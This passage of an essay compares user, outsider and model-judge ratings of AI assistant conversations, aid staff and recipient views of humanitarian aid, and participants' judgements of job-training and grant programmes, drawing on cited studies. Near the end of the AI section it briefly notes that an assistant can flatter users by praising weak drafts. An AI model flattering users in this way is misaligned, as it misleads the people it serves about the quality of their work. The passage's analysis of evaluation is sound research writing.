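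Three people rated 150 of these conversations without knowing whether the task had succeeded. They agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79, and two model judges closely tracked their satisfaction ratings. By the usual standards, a company could have replaced the people with either judge. But 57.5% of the conversations that the people rated as satisfying had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction did not help predict whether the assistant had changed the flight. In the most extreme case, the conversation that people rated highest among those with a deliberately weakened assistant had broken off before the task was finished.

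The sample had an unusually high share of failures. Real customers might also have noticed problems that the panel missed, and would have discovered them at the airport if not before. Still, the experiment shows why a high correlation with human ratings isn't enough to validate a judge.

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested a version of the judge that could see the customer's goal and the assistant's actions in the company's systems, and that was told to prioritize company policy and solving the problem. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed overall, but only 20.0% of those this judge accepted had failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations accepted by a judge that rated how the conversation felt, without seeing the goal or the actions. The researchers conclude that access to evidence mattered more than the judge's capability.

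For many requests to an assistant, the conversation doesn't contain equivalent evidence. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people read WildChat conversations and decide whether the assistant had completed the user's task. The two readers agreed on only 62% of the conversations (kappa = 0.25). Some users had no definite task, and some had only said "Hi". The tenant's task is definite enough, but the assistant can complete the letter and the tenant may still get no money.

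### The same advice for different people

A rater may also lack information that was available before the assistant answered. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The assistant suggests a moderate cut in calories and three or four cardio sessions a week. This is ordinary advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

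To see how much such differences affect ratings, the researchers wrote questions without personal details on eight themes in health and personal finance, inspired by Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. Separately, people with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients at low, medium and high vulnerability, describing their income, health, social support and other circumstances. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of every answer from one to seven, once for a generic user and once for each client. The table gives the average across the three assistants.

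| Advice | Judge not told about the client | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

When the judge was told who was asking, its ratings of the same answers fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" for the most vulnerable clients and rose a little for the least vulnerable. An average over all users could therefore look acceptable while the most vulnerable got the worst advice.

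Real users may mention their circumstances, and Kempermann and colleagues tested how much this improves the answers. They asked 100 regular users of language models per theme which facts they would be most likely to include, and ten professionals per theme which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two lists largely overlapped. The researchers then added up to five of these facts to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, scores from the judge that saw the client's profile rose from about three to almost four, but stayed about a point below those from the judge without the profile.

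All the evaluators in this experiment were model judges, and the researchers didn't check them against human experts. A judge that reads about a client in serious trouble may mark down almost any advice, including advice that a doctor would give. Nobody acted on the advice either, so the size of the gap doesn't measure harm. The direction of the gap is easier to believe, because the anorexia example doesn't depend on the judge. A company could make its ratings more realistic by showing raters the information the assistant had about the user, but it would also need to find out what the user had left out. Users may have good reasons to keep their debts or illnesses private.

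### Users' ratings against outsiders' ratings

People who rate their own conversations at least know what they left out. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposed HALIE, a framework that adds the user's own experience to outsiders' judgements and evaluates the whole exchange as well as the final text. The study covered 1,015 interactions in which people used four language models for tasks such as crosswords and summaries. The model with the worst results on standard tests sometimes matched or beat the others when people worked with it. In the PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people in 75 countries rated their own conversations with 21 models. Companies have long since replaced the models used in both projects, but more recent work has directly compared users' judgements with those of outsiders.

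In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues at Google (2025) had 31 people discuss sleep, fitness and everyday problems with five AI coaches. The participants rated all 155 conversations, and then three professional coaches and a model judge answered the same questions from the transcripts. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical, and counted anything above 0.4 as fair. Agreement between the professional coaches and users was between 0.48 and 0.52 on the AI coach's usability, its bond with the user, and goal-setting, but only 0.25 on whether it had drawn out the user's motivation. The model judge's agreement with users ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, and was highest for goal-setting, where there was more in the transcript to check.

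Disagreement doesn't show that the user was right. In interviews before the study, the professional coaches said that understanding a client's motivation was important, yet users were less satisfied with AI coaches that explored it. Perhaps the professionals overvalued it, or perhaps the users disliked a conversation that would have done them good. Srinivas and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: the coach that asked most about motivation asked too many questions and gave too little advice. Nobody checked whether the participants later slept better, so the study can't show whether the users were right.

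Emotional conversations should be especially hard for outsiders to judge. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with language models. After each turn, they compared the model's reply with a version revised to their wishes and one they had written themselves. Eleven other models then predicted which of two replies the participant had chosen. The best was right 64.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. All the models were better at recognising what a reply had done than what the participant had wanted it to do. Most did no better overall when given the participant's mood and psychological profile, so knowing facts about a person may not be enough to tell what they want from a particular conversation.

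People had trouble predicting the choices too. Three outsiders tried it on seven of the conversations, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some people are much better at this than others, and that a company could improve its ratings by selecting raters who are good at it.

The results were worse for research assistants. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from papers they choose and writes reports to suit them. It did well on a standard test with invented users and a model judge. When 21 computer scientists tried it on their own questions, they were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the test had missed, such as reports that were too vague or profiles that attributed a habit from one paper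 to all of a person's work. The team gave four model judges a definition of each fault, some examples and the same material the users had seen. None predicted users' satisfaction better than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

That failure may be partly specific to the tool and the prompts. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a much larger scale, using logs from a popular Chinese assistant. The test contained 1,000 replies that users had received well and 1,000 they had received badly, judging by signs such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks or a user repeating the question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall accuracy, at 75.3%. It recognised 89% of the well-received replies but only 62% of the badly received ones, and all 26 models were better at recognising the well-received replies. A company that relied on these models would therefore underestimate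 how often it annoyed its users.

Hong and colleagues then trained a judge on users' reactions, and it caught 72% of the badly received replies. So model judges can learn some of what users dislike. In web search, they may already do better than human outsiders. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) found that a language model's judgements of a page's usefulness improved predictions of searchers' satisfaction more than outsiders' labels of its relevance did. Some of that difference may arise because the model and the outsiders were answering different questions.

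All these comparisons treat the user's rating as the standard. That makes sense if the aim is to predict satisfaction, but a judge that predicted it perfectly would also reproduce the user's mistakes.

### What raters can see and users cannot

A housing lawyer working as a rater would notice that the tenant's letter is missing the penalty claim. In a study of an AI tool called AI Consult, doctors who reviewed records of clinic visits in Kenya could spot diagnostic errors that most patients would miss.

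Raters can also compare several letters side by side, while the tenant usually sees only one and doesn't know whether the assistant could have written a better one. They can consider the landlord's interests too. If the tenant asks for a letter that lies about the oven, a company can instruct raters to mark it down.

A simulated conversation with a model judge costs a few cents, according to Bodhwani and colleagues, so a developer can rerun the same test after every change to the assistant. A tenant can't go through the same dispute twice, and may take a month to learn how it ended. The cheap test also worked well for large differences. The better-informed judge ranked 25 versions of assistants from six developers in nearly the same order as the check of completed tasks did. But when two versions were close in quality, it picked the worse one 31% of the time. Developers often have to choose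 between close versions, and for those decisions they would still need the more expensive evidence.

Finally, a rater has no stake in being flattered. The tenant may want to believe an assistant that praises a rambling draft, but a rater who reads the exchange can see that the draft rambles. This advantage depends on the rater being an outsider. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's early training method talked to the model themselves, so it could flatter them.

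## What aid staff and aid recipients say about the same aid

Aid staff and recipients often judge the same aid very differently, even though staff work in the same camps and towns as recipients and can ask a family whether last month's food ran out. The outsiders who rate conversations with AI assistants see much less, usually only a transcript.

### The paired surveys

In 2016, more than 30 donors and aid agencies signed the Grand Bargain, an agreement to make emergency aid more responsive to the people it serves. Ground Truth Solutions, which collects the views of people in crises, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed aid recipients and field staff to find out whether anything had changed. In the first round, from November 2016 to December 2017, they questioned 3,697 recipients and 1,942 field staff in six countries. The table gives average answers on a scale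 from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

| Country | Staff: funds go where most needed | Recipients: aid goes to those who need it most | Recipients: aid providers treat them with respect | Recipients: aid covers basic needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Haiti | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Iraq | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Lebanon | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Somalia | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
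| Uganda | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

In every country, staff were more positive than recipients about where aid goes. The gap ranged from 0.4 points in Somalia to 1.8 in Haiti. Somalia's gap may be small partly because interviewers there phoned people from a list of recipients instead of meeting them in person. In all six countries, recipients said that weak and poor people, such as the elderly, orphans and people with disabilities, often had trouble getting aid.

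Staff also seem to have been unaware of the gap. They gave average answers between 3.6 and 4.2 when asked whether they had enough information about how recipients saw aid.

The second round, in 2018, added Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and reached 4,971 recipients and 1,509 staff. Ground Truth Solutions' *Grand Bargain* (2019) reports similar results, with staff again more positive than recipients on most subjects. Staff gave their lowest ratings to donors' poorly coordinated reporting requirements, and 47% were unhappy with the balance between emergency aid and long-term solutions. Local aid organisations rated their own capacity higher than their international partners did, but rated the support they received lower.

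Recipients' scores hardly changed between the rounds in most countries, but they rose sharply in Haiti. The first survey there took place during the early response to Hurricane Matthew, and aid programmes were better organised by the second. So recipients' low scores at least partly reflected the aid itself, not only a habit of complaining.

### Respect, needs and complaints

Recipients sometimes rated the staff well and the aid poorly. In Iraq, they gave average scores of 3.9 for respect and 2.3 for whether aid covered their basic needs. These average 3.1, near the middle of the scale, so a single satisfaction score could easily have hidden both the respectful treatment and the shortage of aid. The gap was even wider in Somalia.

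The same pattern appeared in 2018. The average rating for respect was 3.8 across the seven countries, yet about half of recipients said that aid did not meet their most important needs, and 58% said it did little or nothing to make them self-reliant. In Bangladesh, where only 24% said that aid met their most important needs, 43% said they sold some of it. Selling aid fits the complaint that agencies were giving out the wrong things, though a family may also sell food it needs in order to buy medicine it needs more.

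Staff and recipients also disagreed about complaints. In the summary edition of Ground Truth Solutions' *Grand Bargain*, 93% of staff said that people who complained to their organisation would get a response. But more than four in ten recipients who had made a complaint or suggestion said they had never received a response. Only a little over half of recipients knew how to complain. Most wanted to complain in person, while agencies were putting their effort into helplines.

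Recipients have the better evidence, because they know whether anyone replied. The questions differed a little, though, because staff predicted what their own organisation would do, while recipients described what had happened with any agency, including ones whose staff never took the survey. An agency could settle the question by comparing the complaints it logged with the replies it sent.

Recipients were more enthusiastic about cash than staff were. Most people who received it were satisfied, more so than in the earlier surveys, and those who weren't mainly thought the amounts were too small. Among staff, the share who said that cash mostly or always led to better outcomes than other aid fell from 76% to 52%. The two groups could both have been right, because recipients rated their satisfaction with the money, while staff compared its results with those of food, tools or shelter. A family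 can be delighted with cash even if a delivery of seeds would have helped it at least as much.

### Surveys since 2022

Later surveys found large differences between crises. *Listening is not enough* (Shea and Sattler, 2022) analysed recipients' views in ten crises for the United Nations. Only 8% of recipients in Chad thought that aid covered their most important needs, compared with 55% of cash recipients in Nigeria. People surveyed in Ukraine in late 2022 and early 2023 said that aid met their needs and exceeded their expectations (Ground Truth Solutions, *Perceptions of aid in Ukraine's changing context*, 2023).

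Recipients also wanted more say than they had. Only 36% of those surveyed in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic thought they could influence aid, but 94% in the former and 80% in the latter thought it important that people in their community could. However, some communities found consultations about their needs invasive or embarrassing, according to a summary by the disaster-relief institute AIDMI (2024) of an earlier review of the aid system.

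By 2025, Ground Truth Solutions had held more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries over two years. It concluded in *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) that too little aid was reaching the right people and that it did not address their greatest needs. Views of aid in Chad, however, had become more favourable. *Less of the same*, a Trumanitarian podcast episode with a Ground Truth Solutions staff member, describes people there as feeling respected and able to give feedback, but still worried that aid did too little for their self-reliance. Years earlier, recipients elsewhere had also been more positive about how they were treated than about what the aid achieved.

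The newest figures from both aid staff and recipients come from ALNAP, a network that reviews the performance of the humanitarian system. In 2025, 67% of aid practitioners rated the targeting of people in most urgent need as good or excellent, and 51% of recipients agreed. Only 53% of recipients said that the aid met their most important needs. A Lowy Institute article, *The aid system is doing less with less, yet grading itself far too kindly* (2026), presents the figures as evidence that the aid sector rates its own work too highly. The gap of 16 percentage points on targeting can't be compared directly with the earlier gaps, which were measured on a five-point scale, but aid staff again gave the higher ratings.

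### What recipients would choose

People can also disagree about which aid to provide. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to choose between programmes that prevent deaths and programmes that raise incomes. It compares them using moral weights, which are numbers that put different benefits on one scale. GiveWell used to take the median of the weights its staff proposed. In 2019 it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya on how they value these benefits. They were the kind of people its charities try to help, though not necessarily recipients.

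GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main methods. In one, interviewers asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, then asked how much they would pay for a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, people said they would pay about $204 for a child under five. Paying $204 to reduce the risk of death by 5 in 1,000 implies a value of about $41,000 for preventing one death (204 ÷ 0.005).

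In the other method, people chose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers increased the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch. The table shows the moral weights implied by each method, where 1 is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

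| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under 5 | Preventing the death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| What people would pay for the medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

The people surveyed valued saving lives much more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell had. They also put young children ahead of older people, while GiveWell had done the opposite. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, many argued that every child might achieve a great deal, or that no amount of money could justify giving up a chance to save a life.

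The exact weights are much less certain than the direction. In the choices between programmes, 38% of people always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. No finite weight can represent that view, so the average depends heavily on how the researchers treat these answers. Some people may also have answered this way because they worried about seeming callous.

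The questions about medicine relied on people understanding small risks, but only about a third could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk. IDinsight based its results for these questions on the 62% who showed a basic grasp of the maths. In earlier pilots, making an imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it, which cut the implied value of a life to a fifteenth of what it was. The $41,000 figure therefore depends heavily on the researchers' choice to ask about a small reduction in risk.

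IDinsight piloted changes to the methods in Kenya and India in 2025. It gave people time to think, had them explain the questions back, and tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers. IDinsight acknowledges in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* that none of this made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were broadly similar to those from 2019, and about a quarter of people still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. The repeated refusals make it more likely that people mean them, but don't help GiveWell turn them into a number.

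GiveWell moved its weights towards the survey's without fully adopting them, citing both the survey and other arguments for giving more weight to health. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) reports that by January 2025 the organisation valued preventing a young child's death 116 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. This seems a reasonable use of the survey, because people in poverty have a strong claim to say what matters to them, but the questions also required them to reason about tiny probabilities, at which they had no special skill.

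### Preferences and results

The economist Jeremy Shapiro has more directly compared how recipients and professionals value aid. About 800 low-income Kenyans and a group of people who work in development put a cash value on common aid programmes. According to an abstract in the AEA RCT Registry (2018), both groups valued some programmes at less than they cost to deliver, but not always the same ones. They agreed fairly well on broad categories but disagreed about particular programmes. A set of programmes chosen by professionals could therefore be worth much less to recipients than a set the recipients chose.

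Recipients also differed a great deal in what they valued. In *Exploring Recipient Preferences and Allocation Mechanisms in the Distribution of Development Aid*, Shapiro found that their valuations of 14 programmes did not vary with how poor they were, or even with how much they thought they needed the programme. An agency would therefore struggle to guess who wanted chickens and who wanted farming advice. Giving cash avoids having to guess when people can buy what they want with it. In simulations, however, voting gave recipients more value than cash when budgets were larger and cash could not buy public goods.

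If recipients know what is best for them, those who get the programme they value most should benefit more. Shapiro (2019) tested this with a randomised trial in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*. Before any aid arrived, people said how much cash would be worth as much to them as each of several programmes, including farming advice, cheaper farm supplies and poultry. Shapiro then randomly assigned them to receive either a programme or its cost in cash.

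Six months later, people who had received what they valued most were no better off than the others in consumption, food security, assets, psychological well-being or feelings of autonomy. The trial was precise enough to rule out any meaningful difference. This seriously challenges the idea of choosing aid by asking people what they would like. However, cash and the programmes also had similar effects on average, so there may have been little to gain from choosing well among them. Cash did make people feel more autonomous and respected than the programmes did, which is a benefit in itself and would not show up in a survey of income.

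Another study in Kenya found more support for recipients' choices. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026) found that most low-income households preferred large, uneven payments to the steady ones typical of welfare programmes, and some wanted to wait for their money. People who received transfers later in the year had higher incomes a year and a half afterwards. But even small changes in how much cash people had when they decided affected their willingness to wait.

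Professionals can also be wrong about what recipients want. *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments* (2021) reports that most recipients in Ethiopia's national safety-net programme wanted to be paid at least partly in food, although economists often assume that people prefer cash to goods because they can spend it as they like. More recipients wanted food when its price rose, which makes sense because a sack of grain feeds a family for the same number of days whatever it costs.

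### Why the answers differ

Staff and recipients disagree partly because they see different things. Recipients know which of their neighbours went without aid, which staff may not see if they don't visit. Ground Truth Solutions' *People at the centre?* reports that in a phone survey of 1,251 people in Haiti after the 2021 earthquake, a major complaint was that aid workers did not visit their communities. Staff know the budget and the rules for choosing recipients, which most recipients don't know. In one survey of people receiving cash in Kenya, 88% did not know how agencies had selected them. Someone who sees a poor neighbour left out may have spotted a mistake, or may not know that another agency is helping that neighbour.

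Information can also get lost inside organisations. *Surveying the Aid Ecosystem* (2026) found that senior leaders reported that relationships with new partners were improving, but field staff did not share their optimism. If field staff see problems that head office doesn't, a survey of managers will probably give more favourable results than a survey of field staff.

Better information would not necessarily change how agencies act, because they depend on donors for money. The philosopher Leif Wenar, in *Accountability in International Development Aid* (2006), argues that aid organisations answer mainly to those who fund them and very little to the poor. Unlike a donor who dislikes a report, a refugee who dislikes the rice can't end an agency's grant. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026*, which draws on data from more than 200 organisations, likewise treats accountability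 to people in crises as a question of power. Shea and Sattler add that even good, independent surveys won't change aid if nobody has an incentive to act on them.

This explains why complaints can persist for years after agencies have heard them. It explains less well why staff think the aid is well targeted, since they can depend on a donor without believing their own reports. But staff who spend their days on the figures donors request may come to judge the work by those figures.

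Aid staff and recipients may also mean different things by success. Ground Truth Solutions (2025) reports that communities in Chad define good aid as aid that meets urgent needs, helps people become independent, involves the community, and comes with clear information. Emergency agencies have traditionally regarded self-reliance as outside their job. They would therefore count a food distribution as a success if it arrives on time and reaches everyone on the list, but a recipient who expects to be queuing again next year may give it a low score.

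Funding shortfalls widen this difference. Funding for each person agencies planned to help fell from $178 in 2021 to $90 in 2025, according to the Lowy Institute's article, while the estimated cost of meeting one person's needs rose to about $255. Staff who spend the $90 well have done what the budget allowed, but the recipient has still received only about a third of what they need. *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why* (Lilly and Pearson, 2026) describes how planners have also cut the number of people they aim to reach. Staff could help everyone on the shortened list and fairly call the targeting good, while recipients are thinking of the people planners removed.

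### Deciding who is right

The surveys asked staff and recipients slightly different questions. Staff judged whether "aid funds go where they are most needed", and recipients judged whether aid goes "to those who need it most". Money can go to the district that needs it most and still miss the neediest people there.

Recipients and staff were also sampled differently. Researchers chose recipients at random, but only from people who had received some aid. People who had received none would probably have been more critical of the targeting, so the real gap may be wider. The staff surveys depended more on who chose to answer. In Bangladesh, 96 aid workers completed an online questionnaire over three and a half months, according to Ground Truth Solutions' *Humanitarian staff survey* (2019). ALNAP openly invited practitioners to complete its questionnaire, *SOHS 6th edition* (2025). Nobody knows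 whether people who respond to such invitations are prouder of their work than their colleagues or more frustrated with it.

Both sides also have reasons to distort their answers. Staff may want their work to look good. Recipients may hope that reporting unmet needs will bring more aid, or they may show courtesy bias, the tendency to give a helper kinder answers than they believe are true. The first motive would lower recipients' ratings and the second would raise them, and an average score can't show which was stronger.

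Settling a disagreement between aid staff and recipients therefore takes evidence from outside both groups. On food, that evidence supports the recipients who said their aid did not cover their needs. According to the Lowy Institute's article, more than 90% of the food rations the World Food Programme handed out in 2023 fell short of nutritional needs, as did about 80% in 2024.

Recipients rated the information they were given too generously. In Nigeria, 95% of people who received cash said they felt informed about aid, but Shea and Sattler report that only 34% knew when their payments would end. In the Central African Republic, the figures were 75% and 36%. Staff who asked only whether recipients felt informed would have concluded that they were communicating well, and recipients would have agreed.

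The dispute about targeting is harder to settle because researchers would have to survey whole communities, including people who received nothing, and compare who got aid with who was worst off. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* argues that evaluators need such representative data from humanitarian settings and don't have it.

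## Whether recipients can tell what difference the help made

The aid surveys mostly asked about things recipients had seen for themselves, such as whether the food ran out or whether anyone answered a complaint. Perceived impact is harder to report, because recipients have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the help. A trainee who says that a course led to a job is comparing the past year with an imagined one in which they didn't take the course.

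Suppose that 100 unemployed people take a training course. A year later 60 of them have jobs, and 48 of the 60 credit the course. A randomised trial shows that 55 would have had jobs anyway, so the course added five. If the course didn't stop anyone from getting a job, at least 43 of the 48 are wrong to credit it. Their mistake is understandable, since each of them took the course and then found work.

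A better course would not necessarily get more credit than a worse one. Four in five of the people with jobs credited this course, which is 48 people. If the same share would credit a useless course, 44 people would do so (80% of 55), only four fewer. And if a factory opened nearby and 70 trainees found work, 56 would credit the useless course. It would then get more credit than the useful one, because the count mainly reflects how many people have jobs.

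### Job training in the United States

If people could answer such questions accurately, evaluation would be much cheaper, since many programmes survey their participants but can't afford a trial. The economists Smith, Whalley and Wilcox tested this in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), using three American programmes that had both participants' answers and a randomised trial. They found almost no earlier research on the question, although evaluators often ask it.

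The largest trial covered the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training programme for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) describes how researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving two in three access to the programme. About 18 months later, interviewers asked those who had taken part whether the training or other assistance had helped them "get a job or perform better on the job".

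The table, from a talk that Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012) gave under the same title, shows the answers beside the measured effects on earnings. The standard error shows how far chance might shift an estimate. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be zero.

| Group | Said the programme helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | $236 |
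| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | $379 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | $295 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | $463 |

Young people were more likely than adults to say that the programme had helped, although it did not measurably raise their earnings and may have lowered the young men's. The programme raised the share of people who had any job during the 18 months by at most four percentage points in every group, yet well over half of each group said it had helped.

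Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, so Smith and colleagues also estimated how the effect varied within each group. They predicted each person's gain from facts recorded before random assignment, such as schooling and work history. If high-school graduates in the programme earned $1,000 more than graduates outside it, for example, the researchers would predict a gain of $1,000 for each graduate. They then checked whether people who said the programme had helped had larger predicted gains. They ran 64 versions of this test, using different groups, outcomes and background facts. In seven, the relationship was significant at the 10% level, which is about what chance would produce, and some of the seven relationships were positive while others were negative.

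They also tried assuming that the programme left everyone's place in the earnings ranking unchanged. The effect on a participant who out-earned three quarters of the other participants is then the gap between their earnings and those of the person at the same rank in the control group. Among adult women, favourable answers were more common at ranks where the estimated effect was larger (a correlation of 0.77). There was no clear relationship among adult men, and the correlations among young people were negative. The result for adult women is itself ambiguous, because both the estimated effects and the favourable answers rose with earnings, so the women may simply have been judging the programme by what they earned.

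### What the trainees seem to have gone by

The answers did correlate with some things that participants could easily observe. Participants were more likely to say that the programme had helped if they were earning more, or if their earnings had risen since before they applied. They also gave more credit to classroom courses and subsidised jobs, which were expensive, than to job-search help, which was cheap. Participants who had a job when they left the programme were 8 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer favourably, depending on the group.

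Smith and colleagues describe the participants as "lay scientists". Working out what would have happened otherwise is hard, so they use a simpler method, such as comparing their lives before and after. Before-and-after comparisons are badly biased in job training because people tend to apply when they have just lost a job or had a bad year, and many would have recovered without help. Other participants seem to reason that so much training must have done some good. That may be why more than half of the participants who had earned nothing in 18 months still said the programme had helped.

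Officials used the same shortcuts. They rewarded local offices partly for how many people had jobs when they left the programme, regardless of what those people would have done without it.

These results have other possible explanations. The question didn't specify a period, and someone without a job might reasonably have expected the training to help later. It also asked whether the programme had helped, not how much. If a fifth of one group gain $400 each and a tenth of another gain $1,000 each, the first group should give more favourable answers even though its average gain is smaller. The estimates of individual effects were also rough. And if the programme had affected everyone equally, there would have been no differences in its effect for even perfect answers to match.

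Participants in the trial may still have had some idea of what the programme did for them. But their answers didn't rise with the measured gains, and whatever the reason, a manager can't use such answers to find out which courses raise earnings.

The results were similar for the National Supported Work Demonstration, a more intensive programme that gave jobs to people with severe difficulty finding work, including former prisoners and people who had been addicted to drugs. Interviewers asked participants whether the programme had prepared them for a regular job. Their answers were not consistently related to its measured effects, but were strongly related to their later employment and earnings.

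Connecticut's Jobs First programme was a partial exception. It limited how long people could receive welfare, but let them keep more of it while they worked. The survey asked how far participants agreed that, because of the time limit, "I went to work sooner than I would have." Their answers were modestly and positively related to the measured effects, especially among older participants. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wording helped, since it named a specific event, largely under the person's control, and made the comparison explicit. But the programme and its participants were also different, so the wording may not be the explanation.

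### Asking about the other life directly

If vague questions are the problem, an evaluator could ask people what would have happened without the help. Smith and colleagues suggested, for example, asking participants for the percentage chance that they would have a job today if they had not taken part. Subtracting the average answer from the share who have jobs would give an estimate of the programme's effect.

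McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, tried this in Nigeria, where a business plan competition had awarded winners about $50,000 each. The organisers chose many of the winners at random from the semi-finalists, so the losers served as a control group. Three years after people applied, McKenzie asked winners to imagine they had lost and losers to imagine they had won, and to estimate their chance of running a firm, how many people it would employ and its monthly sales.

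Both groups overestimated how much the prize increased the size of a firm. Winners thought that without it they would be doing worse than the losers actually were, and losers thought that with it they would be doing much better than the winners actually were. Losers were fairly accurate about their chance of running a firm had they won, but nearly all the winners were running one, so the losers could not have guessed much too high. The answers also didn't show which kinds of applicants had gained most.

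The prize did have large effects. Among people hoping to start a firm, winners were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running one three years later, according to McKenzie (2015). So people can exaggerate the effect of help that works. Gratitude can't fully explain this, because the losers had nothing to be grateful for. McKenzie concludes in the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?* that such beliefs can't replace a control group, at least where businesses are changing quickly.

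A trial in Nairobi produced a more encouraging result. In *A Firm of One's Own*, Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2017) studied young women in three of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Some were offered training, equipment and mentoring to run a small franchise, such as a hair salon or food cart, and others were offered a $239 grant. The researchers later asked the women to imagine 100 women like themselves who had got into their programme and 100 who had applied but not got in, and to estimate how many in each group would now be running a business.

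On average, the answers of women in the franchise programme implied that it had raised self-employment by 12.3 percentage points, while the trial measured 11.9. For the grant, the answers implied 10.6 points and the trial measured 12.9. The women overestimated how many people ran businesses in both imaginary groups, but subtracting one estimate from the other removed most of the error.

They did much worse when asked about themselves. Women in the franchise programme were so sure they would have started a business anyway that their answers, taken literally, implied the programme had reduced self-employment. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues suggest that people take personal credit for their successes, and that those who have learned to run a business forget they once didn't know how. Some of the women also struggled with probabilities. When told there was a 75% chance of rain and a 25% chance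 of sun, about one in four could not say which was more likely.

The Nigerian winners gave the help too much credit and the women in Nairobi gave it too little, so an evaluator can't correct such answers by lowering them all. Asking recipients about 100 similar people looks more promising, but it yields only an average, and the Nairobi women could probably see how neighbours with and without a food cart were doing. A tenant who gets a letter from an AI assistant is unlikely to know how 100 other tenants fared without one.

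### Boys who had a counsellor for five years

Recipients don't necessarily judge better with more time to reflect. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, paired boys of similar background and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would get a counsellor. McCord (1981), in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, reports that counsellors visited their assigned boys about twice a month for five and a half years on average. More than half of these boys were tutored, over 100 received medical or psychiatric care, and almost half went to summer camp.

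The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men about 30 years after the programme ended, when they were in their forties. About two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them. But 42% of the treated men, compared with 32% of the control group, had experienced at least one of the bad outcomes McCord counted: conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the treated men were also more likely to have a stress-related illness and to find their work unsatisfying, and they did no better than the control group on any outcome McCord measured.

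The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the programme failed to help. Two earlier follow-ups had found no effect on crime in either direction. McCord found records for 98% of the original 506 participants but reached only 347 by interview or questionnaire. In a conference paper, Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that when one member of a pair was missing, McCord kept the other, which lost some of pairing's protection against attrition. Northeastern University reports that a later follow-up found no significant difference in how long the two groups lived, even among men who died in their forties.

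Even if the programme had no effect on these outcomes, rather than a harmful one, many of the men still seem to have misjudged it. But they may have been right about other things. A boy who spent the summer of 1941 at a lakeside camp, thanks to an adult who kept turning up, had received something of value. He could remember that accurately at 45 without knowing how his life would have gone otherwise. McCord thought the programme might have raised boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfil those expectations. A man harmed in that way would have had little reason to blame his counsellor.

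### When the help makes today's work look better

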